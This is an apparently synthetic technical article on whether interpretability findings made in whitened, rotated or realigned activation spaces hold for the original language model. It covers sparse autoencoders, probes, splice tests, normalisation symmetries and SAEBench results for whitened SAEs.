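# Do explanations found in transformed activations describe the original model?

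## Why researchers transform activations before explaining them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output. Along the way, the network produces activations, which are numbers that people can rarely interpret directly. Researchers therefore often transform the activations by rescaling them, rotating them, or aligning them with those from another layer or model before looking for parts they can understand. The resulting explanation describes the transformed activations, but the network still runs on the original ones.

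Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, recorded the internal activity of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, at one layer each. They whitened this activity, which means they applied a linear transform that makes the data vary equally in every direction and removes correlations. They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks the activity into separate features, on the whitened data. Suppose the SAE finds a feature that is active on text about court cases and almost nowhere else. That feature is easy to interpret, but the language model itself might not have a feature for court cases, or it might have one that doesn't affect what it writes.

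### Activations, bases and linear maps

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector of $d$ numbers for every token. That vector is the activation, and $d$ is 768 in Pythia-160M and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both parts read a running vector, compute something from it and add the result back. The running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

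$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its share, and where the formula leaves out a normalisation step. The activation after layer 12 is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything that twelve layers have added to it.

An activation $h$ is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and its coordinates depend on the choice of axes, or basis. The original space uses the trained network's own axes, one per neuron. A linear map multiplies the activation by a matrix, $z = Ah$, to produce coordinates in a transformed space. If $A$ has an inverse, then $h = A^{-1}z$ recovers the activation exactly, so the map neither adds nor destroys information, although it can change lengths, angles and which directions stand out. Rotations are the mildest of these maps because they keep every length and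 angle.

Whitening needs one more object, the covariance matrix. Take $n$ activations, subtract their mean, and stack them as the rows of a matrix $\tilde X$. Then

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\tilde X^\top \tilde X .$$

The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, called the principal components, are directions along which the activations are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. Sarawatula and Klindt whiten the activations by rotating them onto these directions and dividing each new coordinate by its standard deviation, which makes the covariance matrix the identity.

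### Autoencoders, probes and interventions

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so that features have to share neurons. Researchers train SAEs to undo the sharing. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, set out, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list of feature values $f$, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation $\hat x$, the reconstruction:

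$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d .$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a feature direction, the vector that goes into the reconstruction when that feature is present. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1 ,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The penalty is the sum of the feature values, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. It pushes most features to zero on any given token, though it also makes the remaining ones come out too weak. A Top-K SAE avoids that side effect by keeping only the $k$ largest encoder outputs and setting the rest to zero, with no penalty on size. Sarawatula and Klindt trained both kinds, with 16,384 or 65,536 features, and had the Top-K versions keep 80 or 160 active per token. An SAE attaches no names to its features. A person,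 or another language model, reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes one.

To train a linear probe, a researcher names a feature, collects activations labeled for it ("about a court case" or "about something else"), and fits a vector $w$ so that the dot product $w^\top x$ predicts the label. This vector is a readout, meaning that it gives the feature's value. It can differ from the feature direction, which is the vector added to the activation when the feature is present.

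Both methods only observe. An intervention changes the activation in the middle of a run and lets the rest of the model carry on from there. To remove whatever lies along $w$, for instance, the researcher substitutes

$$\tilde x = x - \frac{w^\top x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

An interchange intervention instead replaces that component with the value it had on a different input. The researcher then checks whether the output changes accordingly.

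### What each transform is for

Researchers whiten activations because squared error gives more weight to directions with high variance. Suppose one direction has variance 10,000 and another has variance 1. An SAE that misses 1% of the variance in the first adds 100 units of error, while one that ignores the second entirely adds only 1, so training favors the first. Real activations can be even more uneven. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied lay along a single principal component. They trace this to massive activations, which are very large values that early layers write into a few coordinates. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that one direction unexplained. If researchers whiten first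 and measure the error in the whitened space, missing 1% of the variance in any direction adds the same amount of error. However, this also gives equal weight to directions that hold mostly noise.

Researchers rotate activations to find features that no single neuron carries. Inside an MLP, ReLU or a similar function acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes matter to the computation. In the residual stream, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation is supposed to single out the axes, so a feature may point in any direction. To handle such a feature as one coordinate, a researcher has to rotate the space until a coordinate lines up with it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, fits a rotation so that interventions on the new coordinates change the output as a hypothesis predicts. In real models, however, some residual-stream axes do behave differently from random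 directions, so the original axes are worth examining before rotating. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally traces this difference to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which normalises its updates one coordinate at a time, and rules out layer normalisation and rounding error as causes.

Researchers realign activations to compare them across layers or models. Two layers may hold the same information in different coordinates, and so may two models that started training from different random weights. To follow features through a model, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the residual stream activations from all layers. That only makes sense if the layers share a basis. To relax this assumption, they ran a second version with tuned lenses, which are maps that other researchers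 had already fitted to carry each layer's activations into the final layer's space. They applied the lens before the encoder and its inverse after the decoder. To compare models, researchers similarly look for a rotation or another linear map that turns one model's activations into the other's.

### Present, used, or used as described

A researcher who reports the court-case feature could be making any of three claims. The first is that the activation contains the information that the text concerns a court case. The second is that this information affects the model's output. The third, and most ambitious, is that the model computes with the information in the way the researcher describes, for example by recognising a court case and then favouring legal vocabulary.

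Presence needs the least evidence. A probe that predicts the label on new examples will do, provided it clearly beats the same kind of probe trained on random labels. The comparison matters because a flexible enough probe can fit almost anything. An invertible transform cannot endanger this claim, since whatever information the transformed activation contains was in the original too. (It may have been harder to read off there, if the transform was nonlinear.)

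But knowing that an activation contains some information tells us little about how the model will behave. A model can output a wrong answer even when its final layer contains the right one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers took trials that a model had answered wrongly and trained a linear probe on its final layer to predict the right answer. In one setting with about 50 candidate answers, the probe succeeded 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance.

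Showing that a model uses a feature requires intervening on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. They ranked SAE features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to small changes in the feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Sets of equal size that ranked high for the probe alone flipped about 6%, and random sets flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for features high on both measures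 against 8.5% for those high on the probe alone. The probe's features therefore had some effect, but close alignment with the probe was still a poor guide to what the model relied on.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports linear maps that recover a concept's parent from the activations of all four models tested. Interventions along the directions found steered word predictions fairly well in Llama 3.1 8B but only weakly in Qwen3 14B, often despite reasonable decoding accuracy.

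An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. If removing the court-case feature doesn't change the output, the model may not use that feature, or it may also store the same information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from an unchanged output that the model doesn't use a feature.

The claim about mechanism requires more than an effect. The researcher has to write down the supposed algorithm, predict from it what each interchange intervention should do, and confirm that the model behaves as predicted. Even then the case is incomplete, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows with two-digit addition. The textbook algorithm has a "carry" variable, which is 1 when the ones digits add up to more than 9. Using a fitted linear map, the researchers found a place in Llama 3.1 8B where swapping in the carry from another problem tended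 to shift the answer as the algorithm predicts, for example from 91 to 81 for 27 + 64. They then deleted the two dimensions that the map had picked out. Accuracy on ordinary addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model could evidently add almost as well without them. Because networks sometimes compensate for missing parts, the researchers treat the small drop as strong evidence, but not proof. They conclude that agreement under intervention is necessary for this kind of claim but not sufficient.

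An explanation that supports the claim about mechanism is usually called faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. To show how much the two can differ, they imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the sensible-looking highlights and distrusting the odd ones, but they still wouldn't learn anything about how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because a person who could judge it would already understand the model. So the court-case feature being easy to read is evidence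 only of its plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find inputs on which the two differ.

### The splice test

The splice test is the most common check of this graded kind for SAEs and other decompositions that reconstruct the activation. The researcher runs the model up to the chosen layer, replaces the activation with its reconstruction, runs the remaining layers and measures how much worse the model performs. If the decomposition works in a transformed space, the researcher must first apply the inverse transform to the reconstruction, because the later layers only work with activations in the original coordinates.

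The yardstick is the next-token loss $L$, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The score compares three runs:

$$\text{splice score} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $L_{\text{spliced}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss with the activation removed. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 10.0, the score is 6.8/7.0, or about 0.97. Most papers call this score "loss recovered". Under the definition in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% and one that reconstructs its input perfectly scores 100%. Karvonen and colleagues reverse the signs of both the numerator and the denominator,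 which gives the same number.

Researchers usually wipe out an activation by setting it to zero. Some substitute the average activation or random noise, which changes $L_{\text{ablated}}$, so scores with different baselines are not comparable. Delisle and Tan use no baseline and report the splice cost, $L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{original}}$, which is 0.2 in the example.

Karvonen and colleagues consider a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for a good SAE. The splice score measures the quality of the whole reconstruction, averaged over many tokens, so it could barely change if the dictionary lost a feature that is active only on court cases.

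## Writing the transform down and seeing what it changes

The splice test depends on undoing the transform correctly, so the analyst first has to write it down. Call its matrix $D$. In the simplest case, the network's next step is to multiply the activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. If $D$ has an inverse, the analyst can stretch or rotate the activations and correct the weights to match:

$$h' = Dh, \qquad W' = WD^{-1}, \qquad W'h' = WD^{-1}Dh = Wh .$$

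The output is the same for every input, so nobody could tell from the model's predictions which coordinates it was using. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, calls this a gauge freedom, the physicists' term for a choice of description that has no observable effect. The choice does affect the analysis, because feature directions and readouts transform by different rules.

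### Directions and readouts

Suppose the activation is a sum of feature directions $f_i$, each multiplied by its feature's value $a_i$. Multiplying by $D$ gives

$$Dh = \sum_i a_i\,(Df_i),$$

so the values stay the same and each direction $f$ becomes $Df$. A readout $w$ has to keep giving the same number $w^\top h$ when it meets $Dh$ instead of $h$. That requires a $w'$ with $w'^\top D = w^\top$, and the solution is $w' = D^{-\top}w$, where $D^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. If the transform also adds a constant vector $t$, as subtracting the mean does, directions are unaffected because they are differences between activations. A probe with a constant term $b$ needs the new constant $b - w'^\top t$, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out.

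Angles between directions change too. The cosine between $Df$ and $Dg$ is

$$\frac{f^\top D^\top D\, g}{\sqrt{f^\top D^\top D f}\,\sqrt{g^\top D^\top D g}},$$

which equals the old cosine for every pair only if $D^\top D$ is a multiple of the identity, meaning that $D$ is a rotation or reflection, possibly with a uniform change of scale.

The transform $D = \mathrm{diag}(1,3)$ leaves the first coordinate alone and triples the second. It maps the directions $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$ and $(1,3)$, so the cosine between them falls from 0.71 to 0.32. Before the transform, applying the readout $w = (1,1)$ to the activation $h = (2,1)$ gives $2 + 1 = 3$. Afterward, the activation is $(2,3)$ and the readout is $(1,\tfrac13)$, so the value is still $2 + 1 = 3$. An analyst who multiplied the readout by $D$, as though it were a direction, would get $(1,3)$ and a value of $2 + 9 = 11$.

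This mistake is easy to make because software stores both a direction and a readout as a list of $d$ numbers, and Yao and colleagues found published work that treats the two as interchangeable. The two rules coincide for a rotation, since $D^{-\top} = D$, so code that confuses them can work until someone uses it with a transform that stretches. The cosine between a direction and a readout also depends on the coordinates. In the example, the direction $(1,1)$ and the readout $(1,1)$ have a cosine of 1. Correctly transformed, they become $(1,3)$ and $(1,\tfrac13)$, and their cosine falls to 0.6 while their dot product stays 2.

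The direction that reads out a feature and the direction the feature adds to the activation can differ even without a transform. For example, if a feature adds $a\cdot(1,0)$ and an unrelated nuisance adds $n\cdot(1,1)$, the readout $(1,-1)$ recovers $a$ exactly because the nuisance cancels. But adding $(1,-1)$ to the activation to strengthen the feature would also change the second coordinate, which the feature does not affect.

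Trained probes do seem to pick up this sort of correction. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that tell "recovering" from "failed" hidden states, each trained five times on different subsets of the questions. For the least similar pair among the five versions, the median cosine between weight vectors was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The difference between the two classes' average activations was far more stable, at 0.99. So was the activation pattern $\mathrm{Cov}(h)\,w$, the readout multiplied by the covariance matrix. The pattern transforms as a direction should, because

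$$\mathrm{Cov}(Dh)\,D^{-\top}w = D\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)\,D^\top D^{-\top}w = D\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)\,w .$$

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the difference matters for interventions. They built a continuous range of directions from a covariance-adjusted probe to the difference between class averages. They measured how well each direction detected truthfulness or sentiment and how well it steered the model, holding the disturbance to unrelated text fixed. Steering favoured directions closer to the difference of averages in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Researchers still often steer by adding a probe vector directly to the activation. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) objects that this adds an element of one space to an element of another, and proposes "dual steering", which adds the vector in the space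 that readouts belong to.

The rules also apply to maps between models of different widths, although these maps have no exact inverse. Sadeghi and Becker fitted one linear map in each direction. They used the forward map to carry steering directions from model A to model B, and the transpose of the reverse map to carry probes. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of model B's own probes. Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, though only three pairs gave a clear result by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

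### Same predictions, different neighbours

Cain measured how much the geometry can change without changing the predictions. Using two small trained image classifiers, Cain applied $D$ to the activations just before the final linear layer and folded $D^{-1}$ into that layer's weights. On Digits, a collection of small handwritten numerals, every prediction stayed the same and the raw class scores changed by at most about 0.000015, but the cosine between pairs of activations changed by 0.133 on average. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the average cosine change was 0.050.

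Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine before and after the transform. The Jaccard overlap between the two lists (the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries in both lists together) was 0.72 on both datasets, which means the lists shared between eight and nine of their ten neighbours. The effect grew with the condition number of $D$, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. At a condition number of 1, nothing changed. At 20, the average cosine change on CIFAR-10 was 0.08 and about 37% of images had a different nearest neighbour.

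In these experiments Cain chose $D$. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies a case in which training does not determine $D$. A matrix factorisation model, the classic recommender system, gives every user and every item a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. One common training objective penalises only the size of the predictions. Under that objective, multiplying the user vectors by a diagonal matrix $D$ and the item vectors by $D^{-1}$ changes the cosines between items but not the predictions or the training loss. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of $D$ makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero, so no two items are similar by that measure, even though the recommendations stay the same.

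A second objective penalises the user vectors and item vectors separately, which fixes the scaling and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are good measures of similarity. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but not the general caution against cosines. If training holds every vector at length 1, rescaling by $D$ would break that constraint, so $D$ can't be chosen freely. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary $D$ has already changed their directions.

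A trained language model has one particular set of weights, so the cosines between its activations are meaningful as facts about that model. Yao and colleagues raise this objection to their own position and accept it. They add that anyone who wants to attribute such a cosine to something more general than that one training run has to show that it recurs across random seeds and training runs.

An angle can also be a fact about the model and still explain nothing about its behaviour, if no later step responds to it. Attention compares a query vector $q$ with a key vector $k$ through their dot product, and multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and all keys by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ leaves every such product unchanged. The angle between two keys is therefore arbitrary as far as the computation is concerned. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses exactly these angles to decide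 which tokens to drop from the model's cache. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that it works. They point out that two sets of weights computing the same function could lead it to drop different tokens, so the angles between keys can't be what explains the attention computation. (Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, reduces this freedom without removing it.)

Yao and colleagues also sorted common measurements by which transformations preserve them. Any invertible matrix preserves the number of independent directions the activations span, and whether one subspace contains another. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosines, nearest neighbours and the leading principal components. Even uniform scaling changes distances and reconstruction errors.

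### Which transforms the network's weights can absorb

Any invertible $D$ worked in Cain's classifiers because a linear layer came next. Most activations in a language model go through some other operation before reaching a linear layer. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out, for various elementwise functions, which matrices can be applied before the function with the same effect as applying some fixed matrix after it. For ReLU, the only such matrices are those that reorder the neurons, rescale them by positive factors, or do both. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1,3)$ therefore qualifies, but a 45° rotation doesn't. ReLU leaves $(0,1)$ unchanged, but if the rotation comes first, ReLU receives $(-0.71, 0.71)$ and returns $(0, 0.71)$, and rotating back gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ instead of $(0,1)$.

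Godfrey and colleagues checked this on a small image classifier. They transformed the values entering a ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. The network recovered much more of its accuracy when the transform was a permitted matrix than when it was a random rotation. They also rotated the units of a larger image network, ResNet-50, and counted how many matched a recognisable visual concept. Rotation reduced the count where a ReLU acted on the units, but not in networks without a ReLU at that point. This gives an analyst working inside an MLP a good reason to start with the neurons.

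Normalisation is the obstacle to rotating the residual stream. RMSNorm, which the Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models use, divides the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The divisor depends only on the activation's length, which a rotation preserves, so the division can come before or after the rotation. But applying the gains and then rotating isn't the same as rotating and then applying the gains. The analyst can remove the gains from the normalisation step by multiplying them into the next weight matrix, as *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models at low numerical precision, does before rotating.

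*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that an RMSNorm transformer computes the same function after any rotation $Q$ of its residual stream, provided that every matrix that writes to the stream applies $Q$ to its output and every matrix that reads from the stream undoes $Q$ first. Because every layer adds to the same stream, the same rotation has to apply from the initial token vectors to the final output layer.

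Stretching does not commute with RMSNorm. The activations $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ have the same length, $\sqrt5$, but $\mathrm{diag}(1,3)$ turns them into vectors of length $\sqrt{13}$ and $\sqrt{37}$, and RMSNorm divides each by its new length. Applying $D^{-1}$ afterwards restores the original directions, but the first vector comes out at 0.62 of its proper length and the second at 0.37. Because this error varies from token to token, no fixed matrix can correct it. Whitening uses a $D$ that stretches, so an analyst who whitens the residual stream has to leave the model's weights unchanged and insert $D$, the decomposition and $D^{-1}$ as extra steps at the chosen layer.

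LayerNorm, the older alternative to RMSNorm, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which removes the activation's component along $(1,1,\dots,1)$. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out one direction, so rotating before LayerNorm generally gives a different result from rotating after it. Ashkboos and colleagues fold the subtraction into the preceding weights and the gains into the following ones. This produces an RMSNorm network with the same output, which they can rotate freely.

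If the analyst leaves the normalisation layers unchanged, far fewer transforms preserve the model's outputs. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that RMSNorm with ordinary unequal gains allows only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. LayerNorm allows only reorderings and one sign flip for the whole vector. Applying permitted transforms to seven models changed their output scores by at most 0.00013, while flipping the signs of coordinates independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its scores by 105.8.

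| What the activation meets next | Transforms that the weights can absorb |
|---|---|
| A linear layer only | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling of neurons |
| RMSNorm, gains folded into the next weights | Rotations and reflections |
| RMSNorm, gains left in place | Reordering and sign flips |
| LayerNorm, left as it is | Reordering and one overall sign flip |

Forgetting the sign flips can ruin an otherwise correct transfer. Sweeney took a small set of fine-tuned weight changes with which Qwen2.5-1.5B classified sentiment at 94.5% accuracy, and moved it to a copy of the model with reordered and sign-flipped coordinates. Accuracy was 94.4% when the weight changes were corrected for both the reordering and the sign flips. When they were corrected only for the reordering, it was 52.3%, no better than without the fine-tuning.

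### Are the original axes special?

Anthropic's researchers used a 200-million-parameter model to test whether residual-stream axes are arbitrary, as they would seem to be if an RMSNorm model works equally well in any rotated basis. They measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of an activation should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher because a few coordinates were extremely large. When the researchers applied a random rotation to the same activations, it dropped to almost exactly 3.

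However, the model did not depend on these axes. The researchers replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, trained the model and then rotated its weights. The loss, about 3.02, hardly changed. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, and these learned as well as the ordinary model. When every layer used the same rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the layers' own coordinates but not in the residual stream. This pattern led them to suspect that the Adam optimizer caused the tails.

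Later experiments strengthen the evidence that Adam causes the privileged basis and the outliers. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* (2024), trained a 12-million-parameter language model with plain stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't normalise each coordinate separately, and found no privileged basis. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam's method but computed its running averages in a rotated basis, and the outliers almost disappeared. *S2D* (2026) reviews this kind of evidence and concludes that the extreme magnitudes are largely unnecessary by-products of optimisation.

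*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) adds evidence that the basis is free, at least in 12-layer models. Across 25 training runs, Oskin inserted 13 different fixed rotations partway through the network, and the models all reached the same quality. Two ordinary models trained from different random seeds represented concepts in nearly perpendicular frames, even after Oskin aligned them using the directions that the final layer uses to make predictions. Those output directions did match between the two models, so not everything in the stream is free to vary.

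But axes that a model could do without may still carry information in the trained model. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this in 12 language models. For each coordinate of one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate of another and measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap that appeared in every pair of models. The original axes also matched linguistic features, such as grammatical correctness, better on average than rotated ones, and probes for these features relied on fewer coordinates. A rotation fitted to maximise the match did much better than either. The advantage of the original axes was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training.

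These findings are compatible because the architecture does not require any particular basis, but training leaves modest traces of one. The analyst can therefore rotate the residual stream without changing what the model computes, but outliers may become hard to see. A random rotation spreads a single outlier over all $d$ coordinates, leaving roughly $1/\sqrt d$ of its size in each. In a model with 768 dimensions, that is about 1/28 of the original size, small enough to hide the outlier from anyone who looks only at the rotated axes.

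### Four kinds of transform and what each one requires

The weights can absorb some transforms exactly, such as reordering neurons or rotating the residual stream of an RMSNorm model. For these transforms, the analyst should build the transformed model and confirm that its outputs match the original's up to rounding error, as Sweeney did. A feature direction or readout found in the transformed model then also holds for the original, provided the analyst converts it by the right rule. A claim about individual axes, such as "coordinate 17 tracks sentiment", needs a separate check in the original coordinates.

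Other transforms, such as whitening, are invertible but change what counts as sparse or similar. To carry an existing SAE into the transformed space, the analyst multiplies its decoder by $D$ and its encoder by $D^{-1}$ on the input side, adjusting the constant terms if the transform shifts the mean. Its feature values stay the same, but its reconstruction error changes from $h - \hat h$ to $D(h - \hat h)$. Yao and colleagues show that the squared error stays the same in every case only if $D^\top D$ is the identity. With $D = \mathrm{diag}(1,3)$, an error of 1 in the second coordinate adds 9 to the squared error instead of 1. An SAE trained from scratch in the new space solves a different optimization problem and may learn different features. The analyst therefore has to justify the weighting, measure the result in the original model with $D^{-1}$ in place, and check whether the finding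 persists under another reasonable choice of $D$.

A transform fitted to a target needs a different check, even if it is a rotation that the weights could absorb. The fitting procedure searches for coordinates in which the data agree with a hypothesis or another model, so we should expect some agreement whatever the model does. In de Varda and colleagues' experiments, the random and fitted rotations both preserved every distance between activations, but only the fitted one raised the match far above that of the original axes. They scored it on held-out data, which is the least an analyst should do. Analysts also need to run the same procedure where there is nothing to find, such as with shuffled labels or an untrained network, and show that it fails there.

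Finally, some transforms discard information, so they have no exact inverse. The usual example is keeping only the largest principal components. SliceGPT does this for compression, after a harmless rotation. Cutting up to 25% of the parameters left Llama-2 70B with 99% of its performance on standard tasks, but the smaller Phi-2 with only 90%. What gets discarded can also depend on the coordinates. SVCCA, a method for comparing two networks, first drops the directions with the least variance, and stretching the activations can change which directions those are, even though invertible transforms don't affect the correlation analysis that follows. A direction with little variance can still affect the output, so the analyst has to justify the cut by removing the discarded part from the original model's activations and measuring how the behaviour in question changes.

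Many analyses combine several of these steps. Someone who keeps 100 principal components, whitens them and then fits a rotation to a hypothesis has to test the effect of dropping the other components, justify the weighting that whitening introduces, and run the controls for the fitted rotation.

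## Whitening and other rescalings before decomposition

The effect of whitening on an SAE depends on whether the researcher computes the training error in the whitened space or after mapping the reconstruction back to the original space.

### The whitening procedure

Whitening by principal components (PCA whitening) takes five steps.

1. Collect $n$ activations from the chosen layer and compute their mean $\mu$.
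2. Subtract the mean and compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which form the columns of a matrix $E$, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$.
4. For each activation $x$, subtract the mean, rotate onto the eigenvectors and divide coordinate $i$ by $\sqrt{\lambda_i+\varepsilon}$:

$$z = D(x-\mu), \qquad D = \mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_i+\varepsilon}}\right)E^\top .$$

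5. To map a reconstruction $\hat z$ back, undo these operations in reverse order:

$$\hat x = D^{-1}\hat z + \mu, \qquad D^{-1} = E\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\sqrt{\lambda_i+\varepsilon}\right).$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by values near zero. Steps 4 and 5 need the same $\varepsilon$. If the code divides by $\sqrt{\lambda_i+\varepsilon}$ but multiplies by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ on the way back, a direction with $\lambda_i=\varepsilon$ returns at 71% of its original size.

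Sarawatula and Klindt estimated $\mu$ and $D$ before training, from 20,480 activations for Pythia-160M and 32,768 for Gemma-2-2B, and then kept them fixed. The Gemma sample has only about 14 activations per dimension. Even if every direction had a true variance of 1, a sample of this size would give eigenvalues from about 0.54 to 1.6, according to a standard result on random matrices. The lowest estimates are too low, so whitening stretches those directions too far. Collecting more activations takes little compute, so an analyst has little reason to accept this error.

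Suppose the activations vary along two directions with variances 4 and 0.01, and ignore $\varepsilon$. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.1. In the whitened space, an error of 0.1 in each coordinate adds 0.01 to the squared error. In the original space, these errors become 0.2 and 0.01, which add 0.04 and 0.0001. The first therefore counts 400 times as much as the second, which is the ratio of the variances.

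Sarawatula and Klindt compute the reconstruction error after mapping back to the original space, so their SAEs are still trained to minimize the original, variance-weighted error. Only the sparsity penalty applies in the whitened space.

### What whitening did to SAE scores

The experiment covered layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Across the two models, two dictionary sizes and several sparsity settings, it produced 12 pairs of ReLU SAEs and 8 pairs of Top-K SAEs. The two SAEs in each pair trained on the same data in the same order, but only one had whitened inputs.

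Sarawatula and Klindt scored every SAE on five measures from SAEBench. The splice score and explained variance (the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures) measure reconstruction. The other three measure how well individual features match concepts that people have labeled.

Sparse probing measures how well a single feature predicts a concept. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a text is in a given language or whether a biography describes an attorney. For each task, they average each feature's value over each text, pick the feature whose average differs most between positive and negative examples, fit a probe to that feature alone, and report the probe's accuracy on new examples.

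Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether an SAE keeps two concepts apart. The researcher trains a probe to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so the probe learns gender along with profession. The researcher then sets to zero the 20 features that contribute most to gender and tests the probe on a balanced set. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers:

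$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before the change, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on profession alone.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes, each with its own probe. The researcher removes the 20 features most relevant to one class and measures how much more accuracy that class's probe loses than the others do. A score of 0.098 means it loses 9.8 percentage points more.

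| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
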